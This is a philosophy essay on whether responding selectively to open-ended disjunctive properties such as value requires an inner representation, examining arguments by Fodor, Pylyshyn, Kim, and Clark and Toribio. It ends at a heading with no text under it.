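# Does Responding to Open-Ended Disjunctive Properties Require Internal Representation?

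## What is an open-ended disjunctive property, and what is being asked about it?

An open-ended disjunctive property is one that things can have because of many physically different conditions, which nobody could list in full in advance. Examples include being valuable and belonging to the Pope. These properties interest philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists because people, and perhaps some animals and machines, respond to them reliably, and it is not obvious how. A gold ring and a postal order, for example, reflect light quite differently, and nothing in either pattern of light shows that the object is valuable. One long-standing suggestion is that a creature can treat the two alike only if both first put it into the same inner state, which represents their being valuable. Some critics think a creature could respond this way without such a state, while others accept the state but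 deny that it represents anything.

Suppose a clerk has to sort a tray of objects into the valuable and the worthless, where an object counts as valuable if it is good for payment. The tray holds coins, banknotes, cheques, and a sheet of paper with a solvent merchant's signed promise to pay fifty pounds. It also holds some buttons, a forged note and a cheque drawn on a closed account. In a few years it will also hold some form of payment that nobody has invented yet, and the clerk will have to sort that too.

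A *realiser* is a particular physical condition in virtue of which a thing has the property. For a coin, it is roughly a disc of a certain alloy struck at a mint. For a cheque, it is ink in the shape of a signature, on a form tied to an account with money in it. The realiser may include more than the surface of the object, since a forged note may match a genuine one in paper and ink and still be worthless because it came off the wrong press. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* reports the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's distinction between a "core" realiser and a "total" one. In those terms, the paper and ink are at most the core realiser.

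*Multiple realisation* means that many different physical conditions can realise one higher-level property. The usual examples are mental. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, defines it for cognitive kinds and gives the example of memory, which humans have in virtue of the hippocampus and bees have in virtue of quite different structures called mushroom bodies. That debate is about whether psychology reduces to neuroscience. In the clerk's case, the multiply realised property belongs to the things on the tray, and the question is what has to go on inside whoever sorts them. The concept still applies, since theses about multiple realisation cover chemical, biological, social and mathematical types as well as mental ones.

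Polger requires the realisers to be *relevantly* different, and he notes a standing doubt about whether things that seem multiply realised in fact share something physical. Both points apply here. Two pound coins with different scratches are not two realisers in any interesting sense. And if every valuable item contained the same metal thread, a thread detector could do the clerk's whole job, however different the items looked to a human. So what matters for a given sorter is whether its senses can detect anything the realisers have in common.

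These properties are called "disjunctive" because a physical description of their realisers would be a long string of unlike conditions joined by "or". Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, used monetary exchange to argue that economics will not reduce to physics. Some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive".

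### Closed lists and open ones

A disjunction can be long and still be closed. A machine that has to recognise the coins now in circulation in one country can store the weight and diameter of each denomination, and its list is then complete. Being valuable is different because, as Fodor argues, a physical predicate for monetary exchange would have to cover every possible system of exchange as well as the actual ones. He allows that an immortal physicist, looking back when all trade was over, might find a predicate that fitted every exchange there had ever been, though only by brute enumeration. So an open-ended list need not be infinite. But anyone who has to recognise valuable things must act before the list is complete, and can't use physical resemblance to work out the missing entries from the known ones.

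Psychologists met the same difficulty when studying animal learning. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), writing on how pigeons categorise, remarked that it is hard and expensive to study learning with "the open-ended series of instances found in nature". They used acorns as an example. On the traditional view, a creature sees acorns and non-acorns and extracts a range of visual values that distinguishes acorns from everything else. The series is open because there will always be another acorn, but acorns look much alike. By contrast, forty unrelated photographs that an animal has memorised look unlike one another but form a closed set. Valuable things are both open-ended and unlike one another, and evidence about one of these difficulties does not automatically apply to the other.

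Rote learning is the persistent worry in experiments of this sort. *Levels of stimulus control* (1990) ranks animals' ability to categorise in five levels, with rote categorisation below open-ended categorisation, and concepts and abstract relations above both. A paper on bottlenose dolphins, *Evidence for a Numerosity Category that is Based on Abstract Qualities*, argues that most successful demonstrations of categorising in animals could rest on rote learning. How an animal sorts unfamiliar items is therefore better evidence of how it categorises than perfect sorting of familiar ones.

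Moral philosophers call a related problem *shapelessness*. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) describes it as the thesis that the actions to which a moral concept correctly applies have no natural feature in common. Frank Jackson and his co-authors reject this thesis, and Tsu gives it only a limited defence against them, so one should not assume that entirely patternless properties exist.

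### Responding and reasoning

A *selective response* is one that a system gives to all and only the things that have the property, within normal limits of error. The clerk responds selectively if she puts the valuable items on the left and the rest on the right, even if a good forgery occasionally fools her. If she put everything on the left, she would catch every valuable item, but her response would not be selective because she would give it to the other items too.

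Reasoning about the property is more demanding, because one judgment is then used in many later steps. After judging the merchant's promise valuable, the clerk locks it in the safe and records it in the ledger. She may also expect a thief to want it, or wonder what will happen to it if the merchant goes bankrupt, and tomorrow she may use the same judgment in a new way. The philosopher Andy Clark based his case on this kind of activity in a 1997 book. Degenaar and Myin's *Representation-hunger reconsidered* quotes his claim that it is very hard to see how a system could reason about such things unless the various inputs first led to a common inner state that further processing could use.

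Degenaar and Myin observe that "reasoning" can be used broadly in this debate, to include merely keeping track of something or anticipating it, or narrowly, to mean sophisticated thought of a kind that perhaps only language users have. The clerk with her ledger is somewhere between the two. A conclusion about what reasoners like her need does not apply to a device that only sorts, such as a coin slot, without further argument.

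### Three claims

People who say that a system "needs an inner representation" of value may be asserting any of the following.

(C) The convergence claim is that the system has a shared inner state for the property. This is an internal state or pattern, distinct from the final response, that all the realisers produce and that later processing uses.

(R) The representation claim is that this shared inner state represents the property, meaning that it stands for the property and can be wrong about it.

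(N) The necessity claim: no system could respond selectively, or reason, without such a state.

The phrase "distinct from the final response" is in (C) because every selective responder ends by doing the same thing to all the valuable items. Without the phrase, (C) would be true of anything that sorts.

Two machines show how one of these claims can be true while another is false. The first has one detector that weighs and measures coins, another that reads banknotes under ultraviolet light, and a third that compares the signature on a cheque with a file and checks the account. Each detector drives its own motor, which pushes the item to the left. This machine is a *case-by-case solution*, meaning that it handles each realiser by a separate route and the routes share nothing before the response. (C) is false of it.

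If we rewire the machine so that all the detectors close one relay, and that relay works a single motor, advances a counter and prints a receipt, (C) becomes true. Degenaar and Myin give a reason to doubt that (R) does too. One can move a small piece of iron by pushing it, blowing on it or holding a magnet near it, but nobody concludes that the iron's movement represents its causes. They say that anyone who thinks a common effect is a representation needs a theory of representation to show why, because convergence alone does not show it. They do not say that a common effect can never be a representation.

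Suppose the human clerk has a state that stands for value, and that this state is in error when she accepts the forged note. Then (R) is true of her. But (N) does not follow, because the first machine sorts the same coins, notes and cheques with no shared state. A defender of (N) will reply that the first machine works only for a closed list, and cannot handle the merchant's promise or next decade's form of payment until an engineer adds another detector. The reply is fair, and it makes the case for (N) depend entirely on open-endedness.

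One may hold that every capable system must have a shared inner state and still deny that the state represents anything, which means accepting (N) for convergence alone. A system might also represent coins as coins and cheques as cheques, in great detail, while having no state for their being valuable, so showing that a brain or a machine contains representations is not enough to establish (R). Degenaar and Myin stay neutral on whether minds need representations for other reasons, and ask only whether the abstractness of a property gives a further reason.

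### Modest and demanding notions of representation

On a modest account, an inner state represents a property if it carries information about the property and uses that information to guide behaviour. The relay qualifies, since it closes for good items and stays open for bad ones, and its position controls the motor. Schlosser's *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency* uses a slightly more demanding minimal characterisation, on which a representation is a stand-in inside the agent that is about something and can initiate and guide the agent's dealings with the world. Schlosser admits that being "about" something needs explaining just as much as representation does.

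Demanding accounts of representation require more than a reliable connection that the system uses. The state must also be capable of error by some standard other than the wishes of an observing engineer, and some accounts require it to function when the thing represented is out of reach. For the psychologist Golonka, the critical feature of a representation is that it stands in for properties distant in space or time. On John Haugeland's definition, which many in this debate cite, the system coordinates its behaviour with something not reliably present, using a stand-in that belongs to a general scheme of representation. It is hard to say whether the clerk meets Haugeland's first condition, that the thing is not reliably present, because the cheque is in her hand but she cannot directly see that it is good for payment.

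We can't choose between the notions by looking at how scientists use the term "representation". In *Reply to Inês Hipólito*, Favela and Machery report from their own research that neuroscientists and psychologists appear uncertain about which brain activity involves representation.

### How strong is the "could not"?

According to the necessity claim, no system *could* respond selectively to such a property without the shared state, but authors mean different things by "could". If they mean logical possibility, the claim is that a selective responder without the state is a contradiction in terms. One coherent description of such a responder would then refute the claim, however absurd the responder would be to build. An endless table with a separate entry for every possible item is one example.

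The claim may instead concern finite systems. In that case, the endless table is not a counterexample, and a critic has to describe a device with limited parts and memory that still sorts correctly. The argument then depends on how many realisers there are and how much capacity the device has for them.

A still weaker claim concerns systems that learn from limited examples. Such a system has been trained on some coins, some notes and a few cheques, and must respond correctly to things unlike any of them. The example of the engineer who adds a detector does not bear on this claim, because the machine learns nothing when she adds it. What this kind of generalisation requires is partly an empirical question.

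These versions are ordered by strength. Anything logically required of every system is required of finite systems, and anything true of all finite systems is true of those that learn. The reverse does not follow. Every learner might need a shared state, while a device whose designer had foreseen each case might not.

Finally, "could not" may mean only that the best explanation we have appeals to such a state. That is a claim about current theory, and a new theory could overturn it. Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, reads the best-known argument in the field this way. In 1994 Clark and Josefa Toribio described tasks as "representation-hungry" if they involve absent things or properties whose physical signs are complex and unruly. Facchin quotes them as saying that the need for representation is *prima facie*, and that a representation-free explanation of such tasks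 is not inconceivable. Degenaar and Myin had criticized the stronger thesis that cognition about the abstract *necessitates* representations in its explanation.

Facchin's reading looks right on the passages he quotes, and it changes what would count as an answer. A critic can refute the stronger thesis by describing a merely possible system that sorts without representations. To answer the weaker thesis, a critic has to give a rival explanation that works or show, as Facchin tries to do, that the challenge rests on a false assumption.

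### Who disputes the matter

Representationalists hold what Schlosser calls the mainstream view, that explaining human thought and action requires ascribing mental representations. Some make a stronger claim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, Fodor held that only a system that can manipulate representations can respond selectively to a property such as being a crumpled shirt.

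Their opponents come from several schools. Enactivists treat cognition as something an organism does in active engagement with its surroundings. *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* (Kiverstein and Rietveld, 2018) describes their aim as explaining all human cognition without internal states that carry content. Ecological psychologists, who follow James Gibson, hold that perceivers pick up information already present in the environment, so they do not need an internal stand-in for it. Dynamical-systems theorists describe brain, body and environment as quantities that change together under a common set of equations, and some have analysed simple robots this way.

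These schools also disagree with one another. *Ecological psychology is radical enough* (Segundo-Ortin, Heras-Escribano and Raja, 2019) replies to radical enactivists who, as its title suggests, complained that ecological psychology was not radical enough. Schlosser thinks that most of those who stress the role of the body keep some form of representation. He distinguishes a modest opposition, which gives up representations for skilled everyday coping but keeps them for higher thought, from a radical opposition, which gives them up everywhere. He takes the radical position to be methodological advice to look for explanations that do not mention representations. Facchin, who holds the radical position, states it more strongly, as the view that there are no such representations and that the best explanations of cognition do not include them.

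Golonka concedes that because ecological psychologists reject representations, they lack a straightforward vocabulary for describing representation-hungry problems or what the nervous system contributes to cognition.

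## Does multiple realisation show that a responsive organism must represent?

Fodor's claim about crumpled shirts grew out of his earlier argument about money. In *Special Sciences*, he attacked a version of reduction on which a law of economics reduces to physics only if physics has a matching law and further "bridge" laws pair each economic kind with a physical kind. For Fodor, a kind is roughly a classification that figures in the laws of some science. Having been moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower is not a kind, because no law applies to things on account of their having been moved there.

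Monetary exchange is a kind if economics has laws about it. Fodor's example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. In physics, monetary exchange corresponds only to a long disjunction of shells, notes and cheques, and Fodor denies that joining kinds with "or" produces another kind. He thinks it is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat, but not a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat. So every monetary exchange may obey the laws of physics even though Gresham's law is not a law of physics.

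That conclusion is about how two sciences classify events. It implies nothing yet about what goes on inside a person who handles money.

### From laws to representations

Fodor took up that question twelve years later, in *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986). He was answering an objection that Silvers (1989) sets out in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*. The objection is that psychologists who explain what people do by ascribing inner states that represent the world need a principled reason not to ascribe such states to paper clips.

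Fodor held that people have mental representations and that paramecia, single-celled organisms that swim away from bright light, do not. Light intensity figures in laws, and a law plausibly connects it with how a paramecium moves, so a biologist can explain the movement without mentioning representations. Fodor thought the same of thermostats. People also respond to properties that he called *nonnomic*, such as being a crumpled shirt or a left shoe. A left shoe obeys laws because of its weight and chemical composition, never because it is a left shoe.

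The philosopher Randall Campbell examined the argument in his doctoral dissertation. Following Campbell (1990), in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*, one can set it out like this:

1. People sometimes see crumpled shirts, and the fact that a thing is a crumpled shirt sometimes helps to explain what they do.
2. Being a crumpled shirt is a nonnomic property.
3. So no law connects a thing's being a crumpled shirt with what a person does on seeing it, or with any inner state that it causes in her.
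4. But a property of a thing can help to explain behaviour only if some law connects the two.
5. Laws can connect a person's *representing* a thing as a crumpled shirt with what she then does, given her other psychological states.
6. So the property helps to explain her behaviour because she represents the thing as having it, and any organism that responds in this way to a nonnomic property has representations.

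On Fodor's account, light from the shirt has properties to which the senses respond by law, and these put the perceiver into early sensory states. Information in those states provides the premises for a perceptual inference that the thing is a crumpled shirt. This conclusion, together with a wish to look tidy, leads her to iron it. Two shirts may supply different premises and lead to the same conclusion. The property has two roles in this account, since the shirt's being crumpled makes her belief true and her representing it as crumpled affects what she does. Fodor called selective response to nonnomic properties "the great evolutionary problem that mental representation was invented to solve".

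On Campbell's reading of Fodor, an organism responds selectively to a property only if the property helps to explain the organism's behaviour. This is a stricter sense of selective response than the one used in the case of the clerk. Even when someone sorts a tray of objects without error, it can remain unclear which of the objects' properties explains her success.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had published a parallel argument in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). A person who sees a road accident runs for help. Pylyshyn held that virtually no physical property of the scene is both necessary and sufficient for seeing it as an accident, because people can see physically identical scenes differently and physically different scenes in the same way. So it is the person's interpretation of the event that predicts their behaviour. Pylyshyn called properties like being an accident *nonprojectable*,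 and his other examples included being beautiful and being a sentence of English. Tasks that involve such properties are the kind that Clark and Toribio later called representation-hungry.

Campbell treats the two arguments as equivalent, partly because Fodor and Pylyshyn's joint attack on Gibson in 1981 had used "projectible" in Fodor's sense. But Pylyshyn's properties are those that do not figure in *physical* laws, such as being money, whereas Fodor's nonnomic properties figure in no laws at all. In 1974 Fodor had argued that monetary exchange figures in the laws of economics. Taken literally, his later definition therefore makes being money nomic, and the clerk's response to it would not show that she represents anything.

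We can repair the argument by asking whether any law connects the property with the state of a sense organ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy comes close to this when it describes Fodor's examples as properties that are not "transducer detectable". A transducer is a device that turns a physical signal into an inner one. With this change, the argument covers money, and the role of multiple realisation becomes clearer. It gives us a reason to think that the realisers have nothing in common that the senses could detect.

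### Can the explanation leave the shirt out?

One objection to Fodor's claim that being a crumpled shirt is nonnomic is that an engineer could build a detector that picks out crumpled shirts most of the time, and a statistical law is still a law. Campbell replies on Fodor's behalf that the detector would respond to typical features of shirts, so it would miss shirts without those features and react to other things that had them. Its successes would therefore not be due to the shirts' being shirts. That seems right, but people also mistake other things for shirts, so a critic could say that their successes aren't due to the shirts' being shirts either.

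Campbell's main objection starts from Fodor's own account of perception, in which the shirt's lawful properties cause the early sensory states, which cause a further state, which causes the ironing. Laws cover every link, so one can explain the ironing by mentioning the light, the sensory states and what they lead to, without mentioning that the thing was a crumpled shirt. Campbell notes that Dan Lloyd raised a similar objection in 1986.

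A defender will answer that this explains each ironing separately but not the pattern. Suppose Fred always irons his crumpled shirts. Each shirt reflects light in its own way, but every occasion involves a crumpled shirt. Campbell replies that if a real regularity holds *because* the shirts are crumpled, then being a crumpled shirt is nomic after all. If no such regularity holds, then the fact that the shirts are crumpled does not explain the pattern.

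The defender could deny that explanations need laws. A rough generalisation about Fred and his shirts might explain his ironing well enough. But then the property of being a crumpled shirt could explain what Fred does without representation, and Fodor's puzzle would disappear, so his solution would not be needed.

Fodor anticipated a sceptic who says that we never see shirts and only detect structures in the light, and he dismissed this view as "loopy". Campbell considers three things Fodor could have meant. If he meant only that light from shirts reaches our eyes, the sceptic can agree. If he meant that we recognise shirts *as* shirts, he was assuming that we have the representations he set out to prove. If he meant that being a crumpled shirt plainly figures in explanations of what we do, he was asserting what the sceptic doubts.

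Another of Campbell's examples is harder to answer. Fred sees a car crash and calls for help. On another day he sees a Hollywood stunt, takes it for a crash, and calls for help again. We can explain both calls in exactly the same way, by saying that the scene affected Fred's senses and he concluded that there had been an accident. Whether there really was an accident makes no difference to this explanation. Fodor said that the real accident is needed to make Fred's belief true, but this only separates his correct calls from his mistaken ones and doesn't help explain why he called.

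The stunt undermines premise 1, the claim that the nonnomic property itself helps to explain behaviour. It does not show that Fred lacks representations, since we explain both calls partly by what he concluded. Someone could still explain his behaviour by the property *as represented*, but that explanation assumes that Fred represents the property, so it cannot be used to argue that he does.

### How could one tell which property an organism responds to?

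Campbell also argues that nobody can apply Fodor's test without already knowing the result. Being the sun is presumably a nonnomic property, since another star with the same mass and radiation would have the same effects on the rest of the solar system. Suppose someone claims that paramecia recognise the sun and flee from it, and that when they flee from a lamp, they have mistaken it for the sun. The obvious answer is that light intensity explains all their movements. But on Fodor's own account, lawful properties are also enough to cause everything people do.

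Fodor admitted that he had no criterion for telling the cases apart. He offered three indications instead.

An organism may *say* that the thing is a crumpled shirt. This is good evidence because the words express what the speaker takes the thing to be, but it therefore already presupposes a representation. It is also unavailable for animals that can't speak, such as pigeons.

A set of physical properties may be enough to produce the behaviour without being necessary for it, so that the behaviour follows the nonnomic property more closely than it follows any of the physical ones. The case-by-case sorting machine passes this test. The right weight and diameter are enough to make it push an item to the left, but they are not necessary, because a good banknote goes left too. Its pushes also follow value more closely than they follow any one of the physical conditions it detects, even though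 it has no inner state for value.

Other organisms may behave differently in the same physical circumstances, because what they take a thing to be depends on what they know. An example of Campbell's, aimed at a neighbouring argument, also counts against treating such differences as a sign of representation. A cheap chess computer answers the same move differently on level 1 and on level 2. Something inside it has changed, but we need not suppose it believes it should now play better.

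Paramecia fail all three tests and people pass them, so the tests give the verdicts Fodor wanted in the clear cases. Campbell objects that we cannot check whether the tests are reliable. According to Fodor, the only difference between responding to a nonnomic property and responding to the lawful properties that accompany it is that the first involves a representation. To learn which is happening, one must already know whether the organism represents. Campbell says this makes Fodor's criterion useless but not false. Silvers attacked the distinction with counterexamples and concluded that Fodor's arguments for it were provocative but inconclusive.

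### Starting from the correlation

Campbell considers another version of the argument, which drops the claim that nonnomic properties explain behaviour. It begins with the observation that Fred's calls for help correlate with accidents more reliably than with any set of physical properties. That correlation seems to need an explanation, and we have one if Fred represents certain events as accidents.

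But his calls go with other things as well. If stunts always fool Fred, his calls match the property of being *an accident or a stunt* better than they match the property of being an accident. They match perfectly, and trivially, the property of having whatever physical features make Fred call for help. So the defender has to say why accidents are the things that matter, and can't do so by pointing to what Fred represents. (Philosophers know a close relative of this difficulty as the disjunction problem about content.)

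If the defender manages it, the likely explanation of the correlation is that many different scenes, together with Fred's other mental states, put him into one type of state, which leads him to call. Campbell agrees that it is natural to describe this state as representing an accident, but asks why we *must* describe it that way. The revised argument now supports only the convergence claim (C), and the representation claim (R) needs a further argument.

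### Could anyone learn such a property from samples?

Pylyshyn's word "nonprojectable" suggests a problem for his own position. A property is projectible if observing it in some things gives us reason to expect it in the next one. If being valuable is not projectible, it is hard to see how anyone could learn from examples to recognise valuable things.

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), Jaegwon Kim raises a problem of this kind for Fodor's 1974 argument. Jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Millions of samples seem to confirm that jade is green. But if the records showed that every sample was jadeite, we would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about nephrite. "Jade is green" therefore combines two generalisations, and since evidence for one does not carry over to the other, it is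 not a law that its instances confirm.

Kim also argues that disjunctions cannot *in general* be projectible. Suppose observation has confirmed that all Fs are G. Each F that is G is also an instance of "everything that is F or H is G", whatever H is. If those instances confirmed the wider statement, they would confirm that all Hs are G, and we could learn about Hs by looking only at Fs.

Kim grants that any good kind can be written as a disjunction, since an emerald is either an African emerald or a non-African one. He says this disjunction is harmless because the two groups of stones are alike in the way that matters. A disjunction causes trouble only when the things it groups are not alike in that way.

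Kim then applies the point to pain. Fodor held that pain is a proper kind for psychology although its physical realisers form a wild disjunction. Kim asks how this can be, if pain occurs when and only when one of the realisers does. If sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, that is because of how their brains are wired, and we should not expect the same of Martians with different wiring. Kim thinks it does not help to describe pain functionally, as having some state or other with the right causes and effects, because this is the same disjunctive property under another description.

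An "open-ended" list of realisers makes a great deal of difference to a learner, though Kim says it would make none to the metaphysics. Suppose that the clerk takes on an apprentice, trains her on coins and banknotes, and then hands her the merchant's signed promise. If Kim's point about jade applies, she can learn as little about the promise from her training as we can learn about nephrite from studying jadeite.

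Giving the apprentice an inner symbol for value would not solve her problem. As Kim says of pain, giving a mixed disjunction a simple name does not make it less mixed, and the same must be true of a name in the head. Coins and notes may reliably activate the symbol, but that is no reason to expect the promise to do so. In Fodor's account, the perceptual inference would have to link the promise to the symbol, and it would need premises that apply to something unlike anything in the training set. The apprentice might know that the merchant is solvent and that a signature binds him. These facts concern what the paper can do, and she could not learn them from its appearance alone.

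Several philosophers have resisted Kim. Fodor had already pointed out in *Special Sciences* that any two things, however different physically, share indefinitely many properties, and he asked why some of these should not support laws. In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock rejects Kim's conclusion that multiple realisation would disqualify psychological kinds as scientific ones. Fodor returned to the subject in 1997 in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous after All These Years*, but he was less sure the following year. In a *London Review of Books* piece that Loewer (2009) quotes in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, he suggested that higher-level theories may classify things in a way that cuts across the classifications of physics, then allowed that "maybe it's still too soon to tell".

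Louise Antony defended disjunctive properties against an argument by David Armstrong in *Who's afraid of disjunctive properties?* (2003). Armstrong's argument starts from the supposed truism that a genuine universal is strictly identical in all its instances. A coin and a cheque both have the property of being *a coin or a cheque*, but it is not obvious that this gives them anything in common. Meinertsen (2020) maintains that Antony's objection to the argument fails.

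The apprentice doesn't need to settle that dispute. Even if Antony is right that being jadeite or nephrite is a real property, we can't learn the colour of nephrite from samples of jadeite. Kim says only that we can't infer that "P or Q" is a property from the fact that P and Q are, which leaves open that some disjunctions are properties.

A better reply is that money differs from jade. Kim's argument about pain relies on the assumption that the important regularities about a mental state are due to its physical substrate. The corresponding assumption is reasonable for jade, whose colour depends on its microstructure, but much less plausible for money. A shopkeeper accepts both metal coins and paper banknotes because she expects other people to accept them from her. So someone who has watched coins and notes change hands has some evidence about cheques, provided that she has noticed how people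 use them. Kim's problem remains for an apprentice who has only photographs of coins and notes, because she has no such evidence.

### What the argument would establish

If every step of Fodor's argument worked, it would establish (R) for any organism whose behaviour a nonnomic property helps to explain. It would also establish (C), because many different sets of sensory premises would have to lead to one conclusion, "this is a crumpled shirt", which the organism could then combine with different desires. It would establish the necessity claim (N) only for selective response in Fodor's sense, and only if "could not" means "could not, given the laws of nature". (N) would remain unproved for systems that merely sort correctly, because the weights, inks and signatures that the case-by-case machine detects explain everything it does.

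## Why did Clark and Toribio think abstract properties call for an inner stand-in?

Fodor had to explain why paramecia do not represent anything. Eight years later, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio faced critics who doubted that explaining even human behaviour requires representations. In *Doing Without Representing?* (1994), they answered by appealing to the same sort of property as Fodor. But their argument depends on what signals reach an agent, not on which properties figure in laws of nature.

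### The robots and the governor

The critics could point to working mobile robots built by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT. He built them from layers of simple control circuits, each of which linked sensors fairly directly to motors. One layer kept a robot from bumping into things, while another made it wander. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, and no layer kept a map of the room because the robot could sense the room again.

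Randall Beer and his colleagues designed a simulated six-legged insect with a small artificial neural network to move its legs. In one version, an evolutionary search set the strengths of the network's connections, and sensors fed each leg's angle back into the network. Beer used the mathematics of dynamical systems to explain the walking as a rhythm that the network and body settled into together.

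The philosopher Tim van Gelder compared two ways to keep a steam engine at a steady speed when its load changes. In James Watt's governor, the engine turns a spindle that carries two hinged arms with a metal ball on each. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and, through a linkage, partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and open the valve again. An imaginary computing governor would instead measure the speed, work out the error and calculate a correction. Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms in Watt's governor represents the engine's speed, because the angle and the speed continuously affect each other. He suggested that minds may be more like Watt's governor than like the computing one.

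As Facchin reconstructs their argument, Clark and Toribio granted that the critics had explained these tasks without representations, but objected to the choice of tasks. They could instead have replied that such systems contain representations after all. Schlosser describes a similar reply about skilled human movement, which says that unconscious motor programs represent the goals of our movements. He thinks this reply produces only a stand-off, since each side then has its own explanation of the same behaviour.

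In each of these cases, a physical signal can guide the behaviour. A robot near a wall gets an echo, the insect's network gets a signal from each leg, and the engine's speed throws the governor's arms outwards. Clark and Toribio wrote that in such domains "suitable ambient environmental stimuli exist and can be pressed into service". Success there is poor evidence about tasks that lack such a stimulus, and they thought much of human cognition consists of such tasks.

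### The two conditions

Clark and Toribio call a problem representation-hungry if it involves "reasoning about absent, non-existent, or counterfactual states of affairs" or if the agent must be "selectively sensitive" to features whose "ambient physical manifestations are complex and unruly". Their example of unruliness is a property whose manifestations are open-endedly disjunctive.

Writers on the subject call these the conditions of the *absent* and the *abstract*. The second name is slightly misleading. The number 3 is abstract in the ordinary sense, but Facchin points out that it counts as absent here because it sends no signals. An abstract target, such as the cheque on the clerk's tray, does send signals, but none that are unique to valuable things.

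A task can meet both conditions. To know that a cheque is good, the clerk needs to know something about an account she cannot see, at a bank across town. Some of the difficulty of sorting valuable things therefore comes from absence, and a theory that dealt only with the variety of the things on the tray would not explain that part.

Facchin uses the word "abstract" more broadly. He includes recognising the same person by more than one sense, finding the ingredients of a favourite meal in a supermarket, and detecting signals that are merely hard to pick out from many irrelevant ones. The last seems a different problem. If every valuable object gave off the same faint hum, a sharp enough filter could find them all, and there would be no unlike signals to bring together. Clark and Toribio's argument for a shared inner state applies only where the signals differ in kind.

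### From unlike signals to an inner item

Their best-known examples of the second condition are valuable items and things that belong to the Pope. Suppose an auditor has to find everything in a building that belongs to the Pope. The Pope's ring reflects light differently from his robes, his mitre or his staff. An identical ring in a jeweller's window is not his, and if somebody gives him a bicycle tomorrow, the auditor will have to add it to the inventory.

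Suppose she manages this with few mistakes. The Pope's things share no signal that guides her, so something about her must explain why she treats them alike. Clark and Toribio described the system's task in such a case as "subsuming a variety of superficially very different inputs under some common rubric". The system then performs its further operations on "some inner item or pattern" whose content corresponds to the abstract property. Once the ring and the bicycle have both led the auditor to this inner item, she can insure both by the same procedure.

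Facchin thinks the argument tacitly assumes that an agent who gets no usable signal from the target can't get the information from elsewhere in its surroundings either, and he rejects this assumption. Even if we grant it, two conclusions need separate support. The convergence claim (C) is that dissimilar inputs lead to a common state, and the auditor's success is some reason to think so. The representation claim (R) is that this state has a *content*, and that its content is "belongs to the Pope". Clark and Toribio's description introduces (R) together with the inner item.

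### Compression and dilation

Clark and Toribio also described the task as compressing or dilating a space of sensory inputs. Each input is a point in a space whose dimensions are what the senses measure, so similar inputs lie close together. A system that relies only on sensory similarity will treat neighbouring points alike. This gives the wrong answers for abstract properties, so the system has to change the distances between points.

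Imagine a sorter that has to group objects by value but measures only their weight and shininess. A coin is heavy and shiny while a cheque is light and dull, so their measurements are far apart. Both are valuable, so the sorter has to bring them close together in its later states, which is called compression. A genuine banknote and a good forgery have almost the same weight and the same dull surface, so the sorter has to push them apart, which is called dilation. If *f* is the process that takes an input *x* to an inner state *f*(*x*), compression makes *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) close although *x* and *y* are far apart, and dilation does the reverse.

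Dilation cannot separate identical inputs, because if *x* and *y* are the same, then *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) are the same too, whatever *f* is. The Pope's ring and its twin in the jeweller's window may look identical, and then no processing of the two images will tell them apart. The auditor needs other information, such as where she found the ring or what the jeweller told her. So for properties like ownership, the input must include more than how the object looks now, and often it must include memory.

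Even the case-by-case machine compresses its inputs in a sense, since it puts very different objects together on the left. But it does so only in its response, and compression there does not count towards (C). If a system only has to sort, that kind of compression may be enough.

### Why "further processing" matters

Clark's restatement in *Being There* (1997) deals with this better because it is about reasoning. In the passage Degenaar and Myin quote, the common inner state is useful because "further processing can then be defined over the inner correlate".

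Many machines respond selectively to a disjunctive set of conditions. Facchin borrows the example of a car's spark plugs from the philosopher William Ramsey. Various pedal positions change the rate at which the plugs fire, and so does the cruise control, but few people would say that anything in the engine represents what these conditions have in common. The list of conditions is also short and closed, because an engineer decided in advance what would affect the firing rate.

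A reasoner such as the clerk uses one judgment in many ways, so the different kinds of item can't all lead to a single response. Suppose there are twenty kinds of valuable item and ten uses for a judgment of value. If every kind is connected separately to every use, she needs two hundred connections. If all twenty kinds lead to one inner state, and the ten uses start from that state, she needs thirty. An eleventh use would add twenty connections to the first arrangement but only one to the second.

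The saving matters most when neither list is complete. Suppose the clerk hears that thieves have learned to open the office safe. She can at once apply this to the coins, the cheque and the merchant's promise, though she has never before connected any of them with a faulty safe. A designer could have wired in each combination only by foreseeing it. With a shared state, whatever she learns about valuable things *as such* is available for anything that she judges valuable, including a form of payment that she meets for the first time next year. (She still has to judge it valuable, and a shared state doesn't by itself explain how she does that.)

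This is a better argument for (C) than any argument from sorting. It doesn't prove that a reasoner needs the shared state, since two hundred connections are few enough that a large system might have them all. It also gives little support to (C) for creatures with small repertoires. We have much less reason to expect a shared state for being food in an animal that only eats food than in one that also hides, guards and trades it.

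The restatement does not improve the step from (C) to (R). Degenaar and Myin object to this step using Clark's own picture. In the easy cases, such as the robot near the wall, a single physical signal guides behaviour, and Clark and Toribio allow that the robot needs no representation. In the hard cases, the system first combines many signals into one inner state, which then guides behaviour just as the single signal did in the easy cases. Degenaar and Myin ask why processing that starts from this inner state should need representation if processing that starts from a single signal does not.

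A defender can answer that the echo and the clerk's inner state guide behaviour in similar ways but have different origins. The echo comes back from the wall whether or not the robot is built well, whereas the clerk's inner state depends on how she has sorted things, and she may have sorted them wrongly. This answer relies on the possibility of error, which is separate from the variety of the inputs.

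### A proof or a challenge?

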